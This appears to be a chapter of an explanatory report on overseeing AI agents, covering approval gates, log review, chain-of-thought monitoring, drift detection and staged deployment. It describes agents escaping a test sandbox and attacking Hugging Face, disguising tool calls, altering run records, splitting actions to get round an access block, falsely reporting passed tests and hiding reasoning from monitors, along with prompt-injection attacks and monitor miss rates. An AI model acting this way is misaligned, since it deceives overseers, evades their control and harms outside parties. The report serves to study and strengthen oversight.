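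The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large to be chance, but the experiment probably understates how well people protect their own work, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and lost nothing if a file was deleted. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve things from the start. Anthropic ran the study when it was about to make auto mode the default. It did not report how many harmless commands the people or the automated reviewer blocked in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

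In March, Anthropic had written that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The experiment measured how people review when nobody has told them to look for danger, so careful reviewers may still do better than the model.

### Real sessions and outside attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded each session for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It detected harm as serious as damage to a live production system in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

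However, users chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic advises them to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. If they follow this advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious damage, so the difference could appear even if both kinds of review were equally good. The figures also cover only flagged sessions and therefore do not measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

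Apollo Research provided stronger evidence of improvement by inserting artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings. Apollo then repeated the test with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those that the earlier version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. These attacks were designed to find the reviewer's weaknesses, so 7 per cent is not an estimate for everyday work.

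In another outside test, Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode and never succeeded. But only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the reviewer, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent.

### Why an independent test found 81 per cent misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Each simulated system contained jobs, files or services that the agent was allowed to change, alongside similar ones that it was not allowed to change. The agent attempted 142 changes outside the permitted scope, and auto mode let 115 through, a miss rate of 81.0 per cent. It also blocked 19.8 per cent of the permitted changes.

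Part of the gap between this and Anthropic's 17 per cent comes from the system's design. Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode exempts from review. But the reviewer also missed 64 (70.3 per cent) of the 91 forbidden changes it examined.

Most of the rest has to do with what the requests left out. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewers missed 54 per cent of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 93 per cent in Codex and 80 per cent in Qwen Code. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment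 files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Coding agent | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
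|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's figures are rough because its agent attempted only 24 forbidden actions. Its reviewer checked those same actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The improvement is still large for all three agents. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

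The figures of 17 and 81 per cent measure different things. Anthropic's 17 per cent is based on 52 actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The 81 per cent from Ji and colleagues is based on violations of an answer key that the reviewer mostly had no way to know. Their result is a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in everyday use, but it is a fair warning about vague requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warned at launch that risky actions might get through when the user's intent is ambiguous.

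Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's reviewer for Codex caught 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. But a later version of the reviewer missed 93 per cent of forbidden actions in the ambiguous tasks.

Misses rose slightly with a stronger reviewer from the same company, from 77 to 82 out of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code. Across nine models tested with the same procedure, stating the scope cut misses from 58 to 9 per cent, and adding the tools' results cut them to 2 per cent. Without a stated scope, adding the results did not reduce misses. This suggests that withholding the results makes a reviewer miss more when the scope is stated, but Yang and colleagues did not put hidden instructions in the results, so their test could not measure how well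 withholding them protects against such instructions.

### Which decisions people review well

The person who made the request knows whose files they meant, even if they never said so, but they can use that knowledge only if they notice that an action goes too far. People who supervise automated systems tend to accept the system's proposals and stop looking for evidence against them, which is known as automation bias.

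Reviewers who actively check an agent's work can still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A clearer display can make overconfidence worse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

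Showing reviewers the consequences of an action seems to help more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor "report.csv". The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices.

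Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about requests like this, half of which were unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. With the original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps, they approved 32.5 per cent. With a display that combined the same facts into one statement, for instance that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, they approved 24.2 per cent. The difference between the log and the display could be due to chance, but the display also cut the median decision time from 39 seconds to 33. Both were slower than the ordinary prompt, which took 16 seconds.

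Automated reviewers can use the same kind of information. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives a reviewer a short report of what a command actually changes. In two case studies, the report revealed damage from commands that auto mode had allowed. It added almost no time to a typical decision.

People also protect some things more carefully than others. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these unrequested actions. Of these participants, 21 per cent allowed a public post about their travels, while 88 per cent allowed a phone call to the airport.

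This result is much better than the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment, but the conditions were much easier. Participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of them. In a second group, a model approved some harmless actions and passed the rest to the participants, including all seven that went too far. This group saw fewer prompts but blocked a slightly smaller share of the seven, 53.9 per cent. A third group set rules in advance. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about.

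### Which actions suit which reviewer

Routine commands in long sessions suit an automated reviewer, because there are too many for a person to read and most are harmless. Changes that are easy to undo may not need advance approval.

A user's attention is more useful before the agent starts work than after. Users already scrutinise plans, and a plan is a natural place to state whose files the agent may delete or which systems it may touch. The results from Yang and colleagues suggest that stating this scope would also make the automated reviewer far more accurate. However, their scope statements came from the answer key, and a user might leave something out.

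Actions that are rare, hard to undo or visible to other people are worth asking the user about separately. One engineer interviewed in Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, checks each tool call by hand when the agent is working on production infrastructure, and another has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. An operator could also keep the automated reviewer for these actions, since a tired user may miss what it would catch.

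Approval requests have to stay rare for people to give them proper attention. In an example from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions would have required a person's approval in manual mode. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the refused actions, which left three for the user to decide.

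## Reviewing logs and reasoning after the action

A person or model that approves an agent's actions in advance has to decide quickly, because the agent is waiting. Someone who reviews the record later has more time and more information, but can no longer prevent the action.

### What a later reviewer can do

Suppose thirty customers use the email assistant, and one morning each customer's assistant transfers 490 dollars to the same newly opened account. Each transfer is within the daily cap of 500 dollars, so every gate correctly allows it. A reviewer who compares the sessions would notice the shared account and might find that all thirty assistants had read the same document containing hidden instructions.

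A whole session can also look worse than any single step in it. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an agent that got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. At one point it split its work into small pieces so that no single step looked obviously wrong. It eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction.

Later review can also use more computation per case than a check that runs before every tool call, which has to run quickly on little compute. The strongest available model can read the entire session, more than once if necessary.

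Reviewing actions afterward means finding problems late. If the review starts only when a session ends, an agent that acts every ten seconds for two hours will have taken 720 actions before anyone checks the first. The delay matters less when staff can undo the damage, for example by restoring a file from a backup. An operator can also postpone the effects of an action. If payments requested during the day go out at six in the evening, a reviewer who finds a problem at five can still cancel them.

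### What the log has to contain

A reviewer needs enough detail to reconstruct what happened and which control failed.

| Log entry | Use in a review |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and standing instructions | Separating a change in the model from a change in its instructions |
| The user's request and verified identity | Comparing the action with what the user asked for |
| Every tool call with all its arguments | Checking recipients and recalculating totals |
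| Every tool result | Finding hidden instructions and false information |
| The resulting changes, such as altered files | Estimating the damage and reversing it |
| Verdicts from gates and monitors, and the text any human approver saw | Working out why nothing stopped the action |
| The model's written reasoning | Looking for signs of what the agent was trying to do |

If an agent starts other agents, their log entries also need a shared label so that a reviewer can reconstruct the whole job. Customers often cannot log a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examined vendors' documentation, found that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of the reasoning and that some Anthropic models omit it by default.

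The software that carries out the tool calls should write the log, because an agent's own account can be wrong. For example, a coding agent may report that all tests passed when it never ran them. Agents may also interfere with the log. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI disclosed that its agents had tried to alter their own run records. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

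Engineers can make such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that almost certainly changes if the text does. For each new entry *e*ₙ, the software computes a code from the entry and the previous code:

> *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Each log entry can include a code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone edits entry 40, its code no longer matches its contents. Recomputing that code changes the code of every later entry, so an auditor who keeps a copy of the latest code on another machine will notice the edit. This method cannot reveal an action that was never logged, so the software should log each call before forwarding it and refuse any call it cannot log.

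### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. These agents are sensitive because they can access some company systems and read the code behind the safeguards. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives the full conversation, including tool calls, tool results and chain of thought. It reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity, and alerts staff to suspicious cases.

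Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own red-teaming. No real session triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would have recognised such behaviour. Let *N* be the number of sessions, *p* the share with serious misbehaviour and *m* the monitor's miss rate. The expected number of top-level alerts is then *N* × *p* × (1 − *m*). By the reasoning behind the rule of three, zero alerts makes an expected number above 3 implausible, so

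> *N* × *p* ≤ 3 / (1 − *m*)

Zero alerts from a perfect monitor would limit the expected number of serious cases to about 3 in the whole period. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a retired monitor built on GPT-5.4 missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of harmful actions, depending on how the researchers prepared the attacks. A miss rate of 23 per cent would raise the limit only to about 4, but a miss rate of 99 per cent would raise it to 300. If the monitor never recognises some kind of misbehaviour, zero alerts sets no limit on the number of cases of that kind.

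OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees report what they notice, and those cases are probably also easier for the monitor to detect. With 30 such reports, for example, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 10 per cent only if the reports were a random sample of all misbehaviour. The monitor also caught every attempt in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI says this test is easier than real use in several respects.

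Reviewing logs also depends on how much traffic is monitored. In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored, mostly from unusual or local set-ups. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside check of the system as it stood in July. Cross (2026) reports in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* that 99.2 per cent of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring by then, but only roughly 75 to 94 per cent of agent traffic through another internal route was. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident if it had been running.

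When OpenAI published its account, one reader objected to using a company's latest model to monitor agents built on the same kind of model, because a scheming model might not report itself. The researcher who had presented the work agreed that collusion was a concern and that OpenAI needed to measure it. He argued that the strongest models were still the best main monitors for now, because the misbehaviour found so far came mostly from models fixating on completing the task or appearing to complete it. He added that OpenAI checks each session several times with different monitors, including older models.

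This is a reasonable answer for overeager agents, which have no evident reason to protect one another. It is weaker for scheming, because much of the evidence that scheming is absent comes from the monitors themselves. Older models help only if they miss different cases. Yang's results with paired judges suggest that two language models often miss the same ones.

### Chain of thought as partial evidence

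A model's chain of thought can reveal a plan that its actions do not. If the assistant emails an approved recipient a report with a wrong figure, the email alone may look like a mistake. A reviewer would judge it differently if the assistant had written that it intended to mislead the recipient. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended monitoring this reasoning alongside other methods, and warned that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed.

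Such text falls far short of full interpretability. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for it to be useful:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. The text is in readable human language.
3. The text reflects the computation the model actually performed.
4. The monitor recognises harmful behaviour from it.
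5. The monitor catches more with the reasoning than it would from the actions alone.

The third condition can fail in several ways. A model may compute its answer first and then write a plausible justification. Writing may provide extra computation that the model needs but the words don't describe. The model may also encode hidden information in its choice of words.

Researchers test for each of these problems separately because no single test covers them all. To detect an after-the-fact justification, they add a hint that changes the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. To find out whether the model depends on the written steps, they alter the steps and check whether the answer gets worse. To detect information hidden in the reasoning, they paraphrase it while keeping its apparent meaning. If performance drops, the exact wording mattered.

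Even when the reasoning is often honest, an incriminating passage is much stronger evidence of misbehaviour than a clean record is of good behaviour. Suppose that one session in 10,000 involves misbehaviour, and that 60 per cent of those sessions contain such a passage, compared with 0.1 per cent of ordinary sessions. Finding one multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 600 and raises the chance to about 6 per cent, which justifies a closer look. Finding none lowers the chance only to about 1 in 25,000. If models wrote incriminating passages in just 10 per cent of sessions with misbehaviour, a clean record would lower the odds by only a tenth.

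### Why frontier models are becoming harder to monitor

AISI, which tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

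One reason is that models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because these tests explicitly told models to leave content out, they don't show how often models do so in ordinary use.

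Monitors that check only a model's actions have also become less effective. In weakly protected simulated sandboxes, recent models escaped undetected more often than earlier ones, although such a monitor still caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

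In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, but by September it reported that Astra had substantially more control over its reasoning than two earlier models. Google DeepMind found no such increase for Gemini 4 Argon over an earlier model after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. It is also unclear how much this control matters. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the kind of control and the monitoring test used.

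OpenAI studied the causes in November in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). The researchers found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers consider measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. If so, the problem is difficult to avoid, because better text prediction is one of the main ways developers improve their models.

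Developers may be able to recover some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's behaviour. The method improved monitorability both in models where it had deteriorated and in models where it had not. Nobody yet knows how well the gains persist through further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

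### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in how a system behaves or how people use it. A reviewer who judges sessions one at a time can miss small drift that affects all of them. Operators can detect it by tracking a rate, such as the share of requests a model refuses.

Suppose an operator samples 10,000 requests a day and the model normally refuses 2 per cent of them, or 200. Chance alone moves the daily count by about 14 (one standard deviation). The operator wants to know if the rate rises to 2.2 per cent, or 220 refusals a day, but a single day with 220 refusals is unremarkable. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over many days:

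> *S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ − 210)

Here *x*ₙ is the number of refusals on day *n*, and 210 is halfway between the normal count and the one the operator wants to detect. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of quiet days cannot mask a later rise. The operator sets an alarm for totals above 60. In this invented example, the rate rises on day 4:

| Day | Refusals | Difference from 210 | Running total |
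|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 215 | +5 | 5 |
| 3 | 198 | −12 | 0 |
| 4 | 226 | +16 | 16 |
| 5 | 214 | +4 | 20 |
| 6 | 231 | +21 | 41 |
| 7 | 208 | −2 | 39 |
| 8 | 222 | +12 | 51 |
| 9 | 224 | +14 | 65 (alarm) |

With these settings, the chart would detect such a rise after about a week on average and raise a false alarm roughly once in five years. A rule that raises an alarm on any day with more than 242 refusals, three standard deviations above normal, would take about two weeks to detect the rise and raise a false alarm roughly every two years. These estimates assume the days are independent. In practice, the operator would have to allow for differences between weekdays and weekends. A second chart can track decreases, since a fall in refusals might mean a safeguard has stopped working.

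The alarm does not show why the refusal rate changed. The vendor may have updated the model, or a new chemistry course may have brought in students with borderline questions. An operator can tell which happened by sending the model a fixed set of requests every day. If the refusal rate on that set stays the same, the users have probably changed.

The normal rate can also shift for good reasons. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* reports that the share of two- to four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human help rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. A chart based on March's rate would have raised alarms long before October, and the operator would need to reset it.

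### Analysing usage without reading every conversation

Operators also want to know what people use a system for, including uses that nobody thought to test. A language model can write a short summary of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and shows analysts only the groups with enough different users, such as 100 or more. This is faster than reading random conversations and exposes less private information. An analyst might learn that 3,400 people used the email assistant to write to their landlords last month, without reading any of their emails.

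An exact count can still reveal something about one person, for instance if it rises by one on the day that person joins. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to the count. In a common version, the probability of noise *z* is proportional to e^(−*ε*|*z*|), where a smaller *ε* gives more privacy. With *ε* = 0.5, the noise is between about −6 and 6 95 per cent of the time, so a count of 3,400 might become 3,397. If each user adds at most one to the count, the published figure can change an outsider's odds that a particular person is included by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

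These protections also hide rare misuse. If five people ask for help with a poison, their group is too small for an analyst to see. An operator who wants to find them also has to monitor individual conversations, with staff reading only those the monitor flags. OpenAI's internal system limits human review in this way. Users still lose some privacy with every false alarm, because someone reads a harmless conversation.

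### Turning a finding into a control

Suppose a reviewer finds that the email assistant sent a stranger a spreadsheet with customers' home addresses in a hidden column. The gate's judge had checked only the body of the email. Once the reviewer has confirmed the case, the operator can search the logs for other attachments that went to unapproved addresses, and then use the finding in several ways:

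- As a rule, the gate blocks attachments to unapproved recipients unless the judge has checked their full contents.
- As a test, developers create inboxes with personal data in attachments and run them before each release.
- As training examples, the judge receives similar spreadsheets with invented addresses, along with harmless spreadsheets of the same kind.

The developers should keep some variants out of the training data for testing. They can also replay old, harmless sessions through the new rule to see how much legitimate work it would have blocked.

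After the agent tried to get around an access restriction, OpenAI changed the agent's instructions because the original wording had encouraged the behaviour. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring the tests as they ran and reassessed their design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

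By the rule of three, if a failure used to occur once in every 2,000 sessions, confirming a fix takes about 6,000 comparable sessions without that failure.

Developers also have to be careful about penalising an agent in training for reasoning that revealed a problem. Davies and Bearman warn that this puts pressure on a model to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. The same failure could then continue with less evidence in the log.

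## Controls at each stage of deployment

Reviewers can find a failure in the logs only after it has happened, so operators have to set limits on a new system before they know how it will behave. They usually release it in stages, adding permissions or users only when the evidence so far justifies the extra risk.

Suppose a company wants to offer its customers an assistant that reads invoices and pays them. It can start with read-only access, then allow small transfers that the customer approves, and then let the assistant spend up to a cap without asking. The numbers in this plan are invented:

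| Stage | Still unknown | Main control | Evidence needed to move on | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | What mistakes the assistant makes | Read-only access to staff invoices | 3,000 drafted payments, all correct | An attempt to get around a restriction |
| Release decision | How it copes with attackers | Tests with pass marks set in advance | Every pass mark met | A missed pass mark or an unclear result |
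| Shadow deployment | How often the gate errs on real invoices | Customers still make every payment | At most 100 false alarms in 20,000 payments, and 300 planted violations caught | A planted violation missed |
| Limited release, with approval | What happens when money moves | Transfers of up to $50, each approved by the customer | 30,000 proposals, all correct | One wrong proposal |
| Limited release, with allowance | How it does without approval | Daily cap of $500 per recipient | 300,000 transfers, all correct | One wrong transfer |
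| General release | Rare failures, new attacks, drift | The same cap, monitors and log review | A steady, low failure rate | Five wrong transfers in a day |
| Update | How much old evidence still applies | Replay of past invoices, then a smaller release | A correct answer wherever the versions differ | A new kind of failure |
| Withdrawal | Whether any copy still runs | Cancelled credentials | No activity in the logs | Any use of an old credential |

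### The evidence for layers

The plan combines several controls because each of them sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence-in-depth. It gives the example of combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing to reduce infections, since none of them reliably prevents infection alone. Some layers are outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. The report also treats staged release as an important safeguard, because a developer who still controls access has more ways to respond when something goes wrong.

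Evidence that the layers work is limited. The second key update to the report's previous edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), found that attackers allowed ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each had about a 7 per cent chance of success. This finding comes from models released up to July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since done much better on a different set of attacks. But the update also cites research in which attackers defeated several layers by designing part of the attack for each one, so extra layers help much less against someone who has studied all of them.

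Both documents conclude that nobody knows how well safeguards work across the range of real uses. New models arrive too quickly for researchers to test their safeguards under realistic conditions, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

### Internal use

Staff make good first users because the company can question them, inspect their files and cover any loss from a mistake. In the example, the assistant drafts payments but has no tool for sending money. By the rule of three, 3,000 correct drafts in a row would show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000 on invoices like the staff's. If a draft is wrong, someone fixes the cause and restarts the count, and the company can use the draft as a realistic test case for the gate.

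If the assistant searches for a password that would let it send money, the company should stop the trial even if the search fails. Unlike a wrong amount, which may be a simple error, the search is an attempt to get around the read-only restriction, and it means that only that restriction prevents damage.

This stage is harder for AI developers because they use new models internally when they know least about them, and they sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do.

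### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents escaped their isolated environment and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with full safeguards, also took part.

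According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking work in its products, the products' standing instructions, or the automated reviewer that checks risky tool calls. OpenAI had a reason to switch off the classifiers, because a test with them on would have measured the classifiers as well as the model. That reason does not apply to its chain-of-thought monitors, which also did not run on these tests, because a monitor that only alerts staff would not have changed the agents' scores.

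OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the alert of 5 July were unaware of the board's existence |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
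| 5 July | An alert after an internal service failed, which led staff to find that agents had taken control of the service | Staff took the service offline and closed the known weaknesses, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal credentials | Staff began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before the last of these alerts. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

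Detection therefore worked, at least in part, well before the attack. In early July staff treated the problem as a security fault in one service. They repaired the service and restarted the tests without addressing the agents' tendency to attack it. Agents had internet access again by 8 July.

OpenAI states that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym, but ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so the classifiers would presumably also have flagged an agent that stayed within bounds. The automated reviewer provides better evidence, because in preliminary experiments on records of the incident it would have caught most of the dangerous actions in each session that OpenAI tried. The instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product also cut the rate at which models attacked outside systems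 by more than 99%.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the chain-of-thought monitoring in place by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour during the investigation, so the result may overstate what a monitor would have caught in early July. A page would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June staff traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue.

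Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Working on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, they spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found a way to work out the hidden text, but wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and some did so after recognising that this was outside their task.

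Wijk and colleagues also found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some tool calls, so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. They saw this only on a small scale, but it is still a serious concern for later review, because a monitor reading such a transcript would be checking the wrong command.

OpenAI set the dates that the researchers' investigation covered and could redact non-public information, though the researchers say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their remit did not include confirming the claims in OpenAI's report, so they provide no independent support for the statement about production guardrails. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes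 OpenAI's report for including none of its employees' reasoning. The report does not explain why staff thought the test could continue on 27 June.

The changes OpenAI announced in August cover its response to alerts as well as detection:

- The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- Chain-of-thought monitoring is compulsory when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models of Astra's class, it covers all other tool use as well.
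- High-risk code has to run in isolated virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls.
- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

The 30-minute rule may be the most important change. A severe alert now stops the test unless somebody finds a reason to continue, whereas in June the test continued by default. Other developers may need similar rules. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later made similar admissions about their own systems.

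### Deciding whether to release

The payments company can protect its release decision in the same way, by fixing the pass marks before it sees any results. If it set them afterwards, it would be under pressure to accept whatever scores the assistant had achieved. For example, it might hire attackers to run 300 campaigns of 15 attempts each, and require that no forbidden payment gets past the gate. If none did, the company could estimate that such campaigns succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, though more skilled attackers could succeed more often.

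At least 12 AI companies have frameworks with commitments of this general kind, according to Bengio and colleagues. A typical commitment requires the developer to add certain safeguards if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025, three developers strengthened their protections because their tests could not rule out that a new model would provide such help.

These frameworks are looser than the plan for the payments assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they typically set no numerical limits on risk, unlike the rules for aviation and nuclear power. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies comply. There is also no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

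### From shadow deployment to real payments

The assistant now gets read-only access to the invoices of customers who agree to take part. It proposes payments and the gate records a verdict on each, but customers still pay their own bills. Staff review every case where the proposal and the actual payment differ, since the customer may have made the mistake. If the gate would have blocked no more than 100 of 20,000 legitimate payments, its estimated false-alarm rate is at most 0.5 per cent.

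Real violations will be too rare to measure the gate's miss rate, so the company plants 300 test violations. If the gate catches them all, its miss rate is probably below 1 per cent for violations like those. The gate doesn't block anything during shadow deployment, so the company can't yet observe how the assistant responds to a block.

The company tests the assistant's reliability in a limited release, where the assistant can send up to 50 dollars at a time and the customer has to approve each transfer. The company should judge the assistant by every transfer it proposes, including those that customers refuse. Otherwise attentive customers would make it look more reliable than it is, and they would no longer catch its mistakes once it had an allowance to spend without approval. Some customers will also approve wrong payments without noticing, so the company should count a payment as correct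 only after the customer has had time to complain, say 30 days.

### How fast to widen access

A failure rate that is acceptable for 1,000 small transfers may be far too high for 100,000 large ones. Let *n* be the number of correct cases so far, *N* the number of transfers a day at the next step and *L* the most that one wrong transfer can cost. By the rule of three,

> expected loss per day ≤ *N* × *L* × 3/*n*

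| Next step | Correct cases so far | Transfers a day | Most at stake in each | Limit on expected daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers with approval | 3,000 | 1,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Capped allowance | 30,000 | 10,000 | $500 | $500 |
| General release | 300,000 | 100,000 | $500 | $500 |

Each of the two limited steps takes 30 days of transfers, plus the 30 days for complaints. If a month on the allowance passes without problems, the company can then take on ten times as many transfers without raising the limit on its expected loss.

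The condition is strict. An assistant that fails once in 100,000 transfers has a tenth of the failure rate that 30,000 correct proposals can establish as a limit, but it still has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in that many proposals. The company could allow one or two failures, but would then need a longer trial to support the same limit.

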